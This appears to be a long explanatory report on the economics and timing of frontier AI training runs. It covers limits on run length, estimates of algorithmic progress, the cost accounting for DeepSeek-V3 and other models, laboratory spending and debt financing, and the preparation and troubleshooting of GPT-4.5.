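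The developers' choices looked quite different from those in the model. If they had been giving up training time to get better chips, the shorter runs in any given year should have used better hardware. This pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs in the data. The chips were 2.5 years old on average, so developers got only about half the computation per dollar that the best available chips would have given them. Longer runs also got far more computation per dollar than shorter ones, even among runs of more than 100 hours, so most developers had evidently ended their runs well before extra time stopped being worthwhile.

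One reason is that chips improve in jumps. A new generation arrives every one to two years, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually buy the same chips. The model also gives chips no value once the run ends, but their owner can use them for the next project or rent them out. Buying many chips for a short run is therefore cheaper than it is in the model. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the researcher that progress in hardware and software is too hard to predict for developers to plan around.

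The researcher was more than 95 percent confident that developers had not chosen the length of their runs the way the model describes, but still found its upper limits plausible. The data alone suggested a limit of about six months until 2030. If the trend Epoch AI has since measured continued, frontier runs passed that length in the spring of 2026.

Sevilla replied that the limit can hold even if no developer reasons this way. He and his colleagues had already argued in 2022 that competition would impose the limit. Laboratories start runs at different times, and the model with the most compute in any quarter will tend to come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. Those that train for much longer or shorter will fall behind. Sevilla later added that, in practice, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see from further training against the attention and market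 share they would lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

Competition can enforce such a limit only if exceeding it is expensive. A run twice as long as the optimum gets 74 percent of the best possible effective compute, and a laboratory can make up the shortfall by spending 36 percent more. Laboratories' budgets can easily differ by more than that. The argument is therefore convincing against a three-year run, which would need almost six times the money to keep up, but weak against a one-year run. The commercial cost of a late release, which the model leaves out, is probably a stronger reason to keep runs under a year.

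### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress makes up almost four fifths of the total growth rate in the 2025 calculation, so the result depends mainly on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Researchers disagree widely about that rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gave a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

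Most of these estimates come from comparing models that developers have already released. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at families of models that share the same training methods and differ mainly in size, to see how much capability rises with compute alone. They attributed any further improvement over time to algorithms. Capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 points a year among the best models, and a rise of one unit in the natural logarithm of compute was worth 0.168 points. This gives

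yearly reduction in the compute needed = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold

Only three families, all Meta's Llama models, had enough data to measure the effect of compute. The Llama 2 models alone imply a reduction of about 4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models about 20-fold. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no progress to 50-fold.

Whitfill (2025), in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, showed that comparisons of this kind can also be biased. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the method attributes some of the algorithms' gains to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates that progress if those laboratories use less compute than others.

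The highest figures measure how quickly other developers can match a result someone has already achieved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. The compute needed fell about 16-fold a year at the median score, and about 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the scores Scher considered most informative. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable. He added that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. But he agreed that 3-fold is too low for this kind of progress, and his own forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a fall of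 about 13-fold.

Scher's rate is probably too high for deciding when to start a frontier run. Developers who are catching up can save a lot of compute through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. But a developer trying to build the strongest model in the world usually has no stronger model to learn from.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) think that even the middle estimates mix up better algorithms with bigger computers. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained small models with and without the main improvements of 2012 to 2023. In these models they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for untested improvements, whereas an earlier study had put the total for those years at 22,000-fold. However, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, gained a larger advantage over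 the older LSTM design as compute increased. When they extended this trend to the compute of 2023, the total came to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that came from the switch to the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and amount of data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example. Suppose developers adopted the Transformer in 2018, then trained larger models without improving it. If its advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large in 2025 as in 2018, the usual method would record a 10-fold algorithmic gain, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. A developer gains nothing by delaying a run to wait for this kind of progress, because it can already use the Transformer. If much of measured progress is of this kind, the longest worthwhile run is longer than the usual estimates imply.

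One weakness of the evidence for this view is that it relies on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but their total for 2023 applies to runs with about 10,000 times as much. Ho considered this extrapolation risky. He also pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Larger computers cannot explain that improvement, and better data is a more likely cause.

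*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the role of data directly by training small models with combinations of each year's published training methods and each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. Measured together, the gains came to 1.57-fold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found a similar rate, 1.6-fold a year, mainly from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed data. Both figures are probably too low for frontier models, because some methods help only at large scale and neither study covers post-training, the source of much recent progress.

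The next table applies the formula to the main estimates, again assuming that chips improve 1.35-fold a year. The last column gives the approximate date when frontier runs would reach the limit if their length kept growing 1.4-fold a year.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Longest worthwhile run | Frontier runs reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.7 months | late 2023 |
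| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3.9 months | early 2025 |
| Ho, best guess | 10-fold | 4.6 months | mid-2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 5.7 months | early 2026 |
| Emberson and Edelman | 3-fold | 8.6 months | May 2027 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11.5 months | early 2028 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 16 months | early 2029 |

The formula should use the rate of improvement in choices that a developer has to make on the first day of training. Ho's 10-fold figure includes post-training, but a developer can apply new post-training methods to a model whose pretraining began long before anyone discovered them. It can also change the data partway through a run, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. The right rate is therefore probably well below 10-fold a year. At 2-fold to 3-fold, runs of roughly nine months to a year are still worthwhile.

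## DeepSeek-V3 and the billion-dollar run: what a new model costs

A developer's budget determines whether a training run can happen at all and, in Epoch AI's calculation, affects how long it should last. Published cost figures for a new model range from a few million dollars to several billion, and much of the difference comes from what people count.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. In DeepSeek's own tests it did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company put the cost of training at $5.576 million. It trained on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and multiplied the hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2:

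| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips, so the total is about 57 days of work for the whole cluster. Post-training accounts for only two and a half hours of that.

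The figure is plausible, though some observers doubted it. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six. Finishing in the reported hours required about 340 trillion FLOP per second from each chip, less than the 400 trillion that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training compute to predict about 2.5 million hours, close to DeepSeek's number.

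Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), or 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. It also took 11 to 12 times as many FLOP. DeepSeek's chips were therefore no faster than Meta's, and it saved money almost entirely by doing less computation for each token.

The $5.6 million covers only the official training of the final model, and DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The table has no entry for salaries or for training the separate DeepSeek-R1 series model whose reasoning abilities DeepSeek passed on to V3 in post-training. The run also went unusually well, since DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

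A dollar figure like this is also a poor guide to windup time, because some delays add little to the cost but still postpone the finished model. For this reason, *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, gives the elapsed time of each stage, although it adds that the largest model would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. In one stage of post-training, the developers tried four learning rates at once, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours, which comes to about $74,000 at the same price. Testing and merging the results took another 12 hours. A later stage needed only 18 hours of computation but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

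### Rent, wear and purchase

The rental method multiplies chip-hours by a market price. A run on 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour costs

100,000 × 90 × 24 × $2 = $432 million

This is close to what OpenAI probably paid for GPT-4.5, a very large model it released in early 2025. Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million.

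Developers that own their chips can instead count the value the hardware loses during the run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assumed that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more computation per dollar, an improvement they put at 1.38-fold a year. A chip is then worth 72 percent of its price after one year. For a short run, the formula is approximately

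cost of the run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × 0.32 × length in years + electricity

Accountants call this the amortized cost, because it charges the run only for its share of the hardware's useful life.

The last method counts the whole price of the cluster. Cottier and colleagues found that servers and networking roughly double the price of the chips. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, the full cost is about $50,000 per chip. The next table uses this figure for both runs, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

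| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | 100,000 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the chips | $5.6 million | $432 million |
| Lost value and electricity | $5.5 million | $425 million |
| Buying the cluster | $102 million | $5 billion |

The purchase price doesn't include the building or its power supply. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The 100,000 chips would need about 0.17 gigawatts, so a complete site would cost about $6.5 billion at that rate.

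The first two numbers measure what the run uses up, and the last is the money someone has to find before the run can begin. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortized cost of $40 million and a purchase price of $800 million. OpenAI did not have to raise the $800 million itself, because Microsoft owned the data centers and OpenAI paid to use them.

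For the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, cost estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those from the amortized method. The gap may since have closed. Epoch AI got $490 million by both methods for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025.

### Staff and electricity

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments and staff. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total, computing hardware for 47 to 64 percent and electricity for 2 to 6 percent. Staff costs include company shares, which make up much of a researcher's pay.

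The staff figures are rough. Cottier and colleagues counted the people named as contributors to each model, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra, and assumed for most models that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project. They also assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final run. Denain and Wu later found a ratio of about ten in OpenAI's 2024 spending, although their figure covers all the company's research. If the ratio was already that high for the earlier models, staff made up a smaller share of the cost than Cottier and colleagues estimated.

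Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $31 million, about 6 percent of the cost of the run. A developer that can afford the electricity may still struggle to get enough of it at one site.

### Forecasts of billion-dollar runs

Cottier and colleagues calculated the amortized cost of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. The cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Growth was almost the same, 2.5-fold a year, when they used rental prices instead. If the trend continued from GPT-4's $40 million, a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

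Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected this to happen much sooner. In a 2023 interview with the investment firm a16z, he said that the most expensive models cost about $100 million and predicted that they would cost about $1 billion in 2024 and several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025. In April 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that models then in training would cost close to $1 billion, and that the cost would rise toward $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*.

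| Forecast | Cost of a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | $1 billion | 2024 |
| Amodei, 2023 | several billion, perhaps $10 billion | 2025 |
| Amodei, 2024 | close to $1 billion | late 2024 or early 2025 |
| Amodei, 2024 | $5 billion to $10 billion | 2025 and 2026 |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | $1 billion | start of 2027 |

On public estimates, single runs have cost far less than Amodei predicted. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of all the models OpenAI trained in 2024 and then released cost about $500 million in total, so none of them would have cost $1 billion. Grok 4's run in 2025 cost an estimated $490 million, well above the roughly $310 million implied by the trend that Cottier and colleagues had found. Since then, the highest cost of a single run has fallen behind that trend. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg found that the most expensive run in Epoch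 AI's database as of July 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. At the trend's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, it would have cost about 18 times as much.

A billion-dollar run may already have taken place without appearing in these estimates. Epoch AI's database covers only some models, and even the Grok 4 figure is based on vague public statements by xAI. The forecast by Cottier and colleagues therefore looks roughly right or slightly early. For single runs, Amodei's forecasts seem to be off by a factor of two or more for 2024 and by a factor of about 20 for the top of his 2025 range.

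Amodei's figures look much better as forecasts of a laboratory's total spending on new models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, published in May 2026, said that developing a leading model took billions of dollars and that only five companies had been able to afford it. OpenAI had spent $5 billion on compute for research and development as early as 2024. Spending rose about as fast as Amodei expected, but laboratories put most of it into work other than one enormous final run.

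### How cost can slow the next model

If budgets stayed the same, training runs would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. At 1.35-fold more computation per dollar each year, a developer would wait almost eight years to afford a run ten times as large. If its budget also grew 2.4-fold a year, the wait would be about two years.

High costs also limit the number of companies that can set the pace. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million on all their research and development compute in about a year, according to Denain and Wu. Neither could have paid for Grok 4's final run. For some developers, the obstacle is access to chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

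A failed run wastes money and time. The 100,000-chip run in the example costs $4.8 million a day. If its developers discover a flaw after 60 days that forces them to start over, they have lost $288 million and two months, and a successful second attempt brings the total to $720 million and five months. Developers can usually return to a checkpoint and lose much less. But a company that can afford only one attempt has a strong reason to do more tests first, which also lengthens the windup.

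A company also has little time to earn back the cost of a new model. From August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, OpenAI's total revenue was about $6 billion, according to Epoch AI, and this had to cover serving customers as well as research. Some of the research behind one model helps with the next, so its cost does not have to be recovered from a single model's revenue. But slowing down to save money could make a company less competitive. Anthropic wrote in its draft IPO prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive, as reported in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

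Laboratories have to commit money long before they know what they will earn. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei as saying that building and reserving a data center takes one to two years, while Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If a company orders enough computing for tenfold growth and its revenue grows only fivefold, it has to pay for about twice as much as its revenue supports. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away or take chips from research.

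### Revenue and spending since 2023

So far, money has grown fast enough to keep these limits at a distance. Anthropic's figures, which Epoch AI and several news organizations have taken largely from its share-sale documents, show how quickly:

| Period | Revenue | Spending on compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2023 | not given | $0.43 billion |
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion |
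| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | nearly $10 billion |

Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in the entire first half. At that rate, every four or five days it spends as much as Grok 4's training run cost. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, faster than the cost of single runs has grown. Not all of this money goes to new models. Anthropic spent $9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, and at least $5.9 billion of that, enough to pay for 12 runs like Grok 4's, went to training, research and its own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

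OpenAI's revenue has also grown quickly. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that it rose from a yearly rate of $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later.

Anthropic's immediate problem in 2026 was a shortage of computers. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand in the third quarter exceeded what it had booked. It bought another $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic had the money to pay extra for immediate capacity and was trying to avoid delays caused by construction and chip supply.

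### Borrowing to build

Laboratories can pay for their clusters with loans as well as revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced the financing of a $50 billion building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of loans connected with the program, and lenders had agreed to much of this before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

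The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Investors lend the money to a company that exists only for this deal, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the equipment, and the chip designer Broadcom covers much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom does this because it profits from every chip Google's customers use.

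The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, and investors charged 8.5 percent interest on it, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed loans. Part of the difference is because holders of the guaranteed debt are repaid first. Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for data centers at five sites, where Google has promised to cover some of the losses if the company renting them stops paying.

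These arrangements turn a purchase of tens of billions of dollars into a series of payments that a fast-growing company can afford. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The evidence for this is strong for the next year or two, because lenders have already committed the money, but weaker for later years, because the loans depend on guarantees from suppliers whose own spending is growing very fast. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). In June, Epoch AI calculated that the investments of these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash their businesses generate by the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep increasing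 their investments.

Spending on this scale cannot keep multiplying for long. Global AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Ten times that amount would equal about a third of annual US output. Investment would reach that level in about four years if it grew 77 percent a year.

### What happens if the money slows

By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, almost all of it on computing. About $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year. Anthropic can therefore probably meet the next year's payments, but its ability to meet later ones depends on growth. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts would cost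 an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything, about 50% more than its current annual revenue.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*, though the lower rate is still almost fivefold a year. The company also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, partly because of higher computing costs and a $2 billion charge linked to a donation-matching program. A larger danger is that customers may settle for cheaper models. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* points out that businesses have begun to move work to models behind the frontier, which makes it harder to charge enough for the best ones. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its commitments if that happens.

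Shares tied to AI fell in the autumn of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported widespread doubts about whether the industry was in a bubble. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public that year. When share prices fall, a laboratory raises less money for each share it sells, and the drop can make lenders and guarantors more cautious. Digitec reported that Anthropic expected to raise more than $100 billion by going public, and that the investment company Blackstone expected its debt to be rated just below investment grade, which would raise its interest costs.

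A shortage of money would probably take time to affect new models. Laboratories have already contracted for much of the computing they will use in 2027, so lenders who withdrew now would mainly reduce the supply of chips in 2028 and later. The effect would come sooner if a laboratory needed cash so badly that it moved chips from research to paying customers.

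## GPT-4.5: the experiments that come before a large run

A lab with enough money and chips still has to find out what to train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as the company's largest and best model for chat so far. In a discussion recorded that year, members of the team explained how they had prepared and trained it. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarizes the discussion, and *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes parts of it at length.

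### Two years for one model

The team began the project about two years before the discussion, when it knew that a large new cluster was on the way. It worked on the model for about a year before it started the final run. Epoch AI estimates that the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Together, these statements give an approximate timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Planning and trials begin |
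| August to November 2023 | Model designers and computer engineers start to work much more closely together |
| May 2024 | The final run probably begins |
| September 2024 | The final run probably ends |
| February 27, 2025 | OpenAI releases the model |

The final run therefore took only about 4 of the first 16 months. If twice as many chips had halved its length, the run would have ended after 14 months. Post-training and tests followed, so the windup time was between 16 and 21 months.

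The experiments could have delayed the model by a year at most. The delay may have been shorter, because OpenAI was also waiting for its new computers during that time. If the computers were not ready before May 2024, faster experiments would not have brought the run forward.

OpenAI wanted GPT-4.5 to be ten times "smarter" than GPT-4. In OpenAI's numbering, a whole step stands for a 100-fold increase, so half a step stands for a 10-fold one. The team said the work took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

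### Testing an idea on small models

The team started from GPT-4's setup, which it knew to be stable, and added changes one at a time, according to the company blog Timewell. After each one, it checked that the change still helped as the models grew. If a developer makes ten changes at once and the model gets worse, the developer can't tell which change caused the problem.

Developers compare two versions by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to a typical probability of 7 percent, and a loss of 1.93 to about 15 percent.

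The choice of test text matters because a model can do well on text it saw in training by memorizing it. OpenAI trains on so much of the internet that unseen text is hard to find. The team's best test was the company's internal code, which it knew was not online.

One small comparison says little about a large model. Developers therefore train a series of models of increasing size, often called a scaling ladder, and fit a curve to the results. This curve is a scaling law, and a common form is

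loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b describe how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it falls as compute grows.

Suppose that models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP have losses of 2.60, 2.40 and 2.24. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ lowered the loss by 0.20, and going from 10²¹ to 10²² lowered it by 0.16, which is 80 percent as much. On a curve of this form, every further tenfold increase in compute also achieves 80 percent of the improvement before it. The next three are worth 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082, so the forecast for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is

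2.24 − 0.128 − 0.102 − 0.082 ≈ 1.93

If the improvements keep shrinking at this rate, the loss approaches a floor of 1.60.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third model's loss were 2.25 instead of 2.24, each improvement would be only 75 percent of the one before, and the forecast would be 1.99. A mistake of 0.01 in one measurement would shift the forecast by 0.06, most of the improvement expected from the last tenfold increase in compute. Developers reduce such errors by training more models, but they still have to extrapolate a long way. When Meta planned Llama 3.1 405B, the largest models in its scaling study used 10²² FLOP, and the final run used almost 4,000 times as much.

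### How a good idea can fail at full size

A design change that helps small models can harm large ones. The next table again uses invented numbers. The standard design follows the curve from the example. The changed design starts with a lower loss but improves more slowly, by 82 percent of the previous improvement at each step instead of 80 percent.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, standard design | Loss, changed design |
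|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.600 | 2.540 |
| 10²¹ | 2.400 | 2.371 |
| 10²² | 2.240 | 2.232 |
| 10²³ | 2.112 | 2.118 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.010 | 2.025 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.928 | 1.948 |

The changed design performs better than the standard one at the three smallest sizes. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the standard design would need 1.9 times as much compute to match it. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the standard design needs only about half as much compute to do equally well, so a developer that had tested the change only on the smallest model would waste nearly half of its final run. A developer that ran the whole series of tests could see the warning, because the advantage shrinks from 0.060 to 0.029 and then to 0.008.

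This can happen, for example, when a change builds a rule about language into the model. A small model benefits because it could not have learned the rule itself, while a large one might have learned something better from the data. Small tests can also undervalue a change. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a test on very small models would have understated it.

According to Timewell, small experiments often show gains that disappear or reverse at large scale, and OpenAI did trial runs to catch them. Even so, the GPT-4.5 team was surprised during the final run by how differently the parts of its work scaled.

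### Carrying settings over to a larger model

A comparison between two designs is fair only if each has suitable settings, and the best settings change with size. For example, a learning rate that works well for a small model can make a large one unstable. In a wider model, each calculation adds up more numbers, so adjusting every parameter by the same amount changes the result more.

Developers can search for the best learning rate on a small model and use a rule to convert it for a larger one. One such rule, maximal update parametrization, makes the learning rate for most parameters inversely proportional to the model's width with an optimizer such as AdamW. If the best rate for a model 1,000 numbers wide is 0.008, a model 8,000 wide should use about 0.001.

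These rules are less reliable when the number of layers, the batch size or the amount of data changes as well. Developers therefore repeat the search at several sizes to see whether the rule holds, much as the K2 Team compared batch sizes on three small models before training its largest one.

### The rehearsal and the decision to start

Before committing to the final run, OpenAI did what the team called "a number of very large de-risking runs". These rehearsals run the new design on a large part of the data center for a limited time, adding a point to the curve much closer to the final size. In the example with the uncertain measurement, the two curves predict losses of 2.01 and 2.05 at 10²⁴ FLOP, so a rehearsal of that size could show which curve is right using a tenth of the final run's compute. Rehearsals also test the computers and software under conditions that small models don't create.

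The GPT-4.5 team said that it almost always starts a run with many unresolved issues, because fixing them all first would delay the run unreasonably. Waiting is expensive if the new chips sit idle. If OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, as Epoch AI estimates, a month of idle time at $2 per GPU-hour would cost between $58 million and $144 million.

Even an accurate forecast of the loss does not show what a model will be able to do. The team found abilities in GPT-4.5 that nobody had predicted, and said people liked the model much more than the team had expected. *GPT 4.5* is more critical, arguing that the model was not very interesting and did not justify what it cost to run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the $5 it charged for GPT-4o, and a scaling law could not have predicted whether customers would pay that much.

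### What went wrong during the run

OpenAI did not have enough chips in one cluster for GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said the team had to train across several clusters and could not have used the software it used for GPT-4. Failures were frequent early in the run, as they usually are with a new generation of hardware, and became much rarer as the engineers came to understand the machines.

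The strangest problem came from a bug in PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use. The run crashed about once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that the fault was easy to dismiss. The team also saw several other unexplained symptoms and voted on the likely cause. The correct explanation, an error in PyTorch's function for adding up numbers, got the fewest votes. OpenAI had written its own code for most of the heavy calculations and used PyTorch only for a few unusual operations, so its run reached a part of the library that most users never touch. When an engineer fixed the bug, the other symptoms disappeared too.

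A small experiment would probably not have revealed this fault. A trial of a few hundred steps might have finished without a crash, and a team that saw a crash could easily have blamed a faulty chip. The engineers had built tools to distinguish hardware faults, corrupted data and mistakes in their own code, but they still had to interpret unclear signals. One member of the team said that results that looked really bad turned out to be fine about half the time.

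Repairs shortened the run considerably. The team's status tracker at first showed an expected finish about two years away, and the estimate came down as the engineers solved problems. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 90 to 165 days. If the early projection was roughly right, the repairs saved more time than doubling the number of chips could have. Some changes the team made to the training partway through also helped more than it had expected.

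Tootoonchian said that the system had been at the edge of what the team could keep up with, and that another tenfold increase would require computers that tolerate faults with less human help. The team also said that it was no longer short of compute for its best models in the way it had been up to GPT-4, but that it now had too little of some kinds of data. It expected to progress by getting more out of the same data, through gains of 10 percent here and 20 percent there. Five gains of each size would make the data go about four times as far. Each gain has to pass its own series of tests, so this kind of progress requires many experiments.

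A large training run is easier to repeat because of what the laboratory learned the first time. According to Deciphr AI's summary, retraining a model like GPT-4 had since become more manageable for OpenAI. The windup was long mostly because OpenAI was doing something for the first time.

### How OpenAI divided its compute

Epoch AI estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. It started from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion. But OpenAI was spreading its research costs over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024, bringing the total to $5 billion.

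To estimate the part that went to final runs, Epoch AI looked at the models OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025, since models usually come out some months after training. It estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the likely cluster size and the length of the run. For GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and others, it started from rough ranges of training FLOP. Together these runs cost about $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5.

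Both numbers are uncertain. OpenAI prepared the documents in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last three months of the year. If the company spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion. GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion with the largest cluster, the longest run and the highest price that Epoch AI considered likely, but this is still less than a quarter of $5 billion. The conclusion that final runs were a minority of the spending is therefore much safer than any estimate of their exact share.

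Only part of the $4.5 billion OpenAI spent went to preparatory experiments for its released models, because some of it paid for basic research and unreleased models. Much of the preparation for GPT-4.5 took place in 2023, outside the period these figures cover, and some of the 2024 spending was for later models. The cost of the experiments behind GPT-4.5 alone is not public.

### Evidence from other laboratories

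Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute in documents published before they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the rental cost of the companies' final runs from the models' total FLOP. For pretraining, they assumed a utilization of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The results are rough, because these two ranges alone can change the estimated cost of a run by a factor of almost five.

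Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because followers can avoid many failed experiments by learning from published papers and the leaders' models. MiniMax seems to fit. Its share of 22.6 percent was about twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But the result depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's Hailuo video models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, though this is an underestimate because the company's research spending still includes its work on video. Z.ai doesn't seem to fit the expectation, since its share was close to OpenAI's.

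Three companies are too few to show that followers need fewer experiments. If followers do need fewer, a frontier model has a longer windup time than a copy of it.

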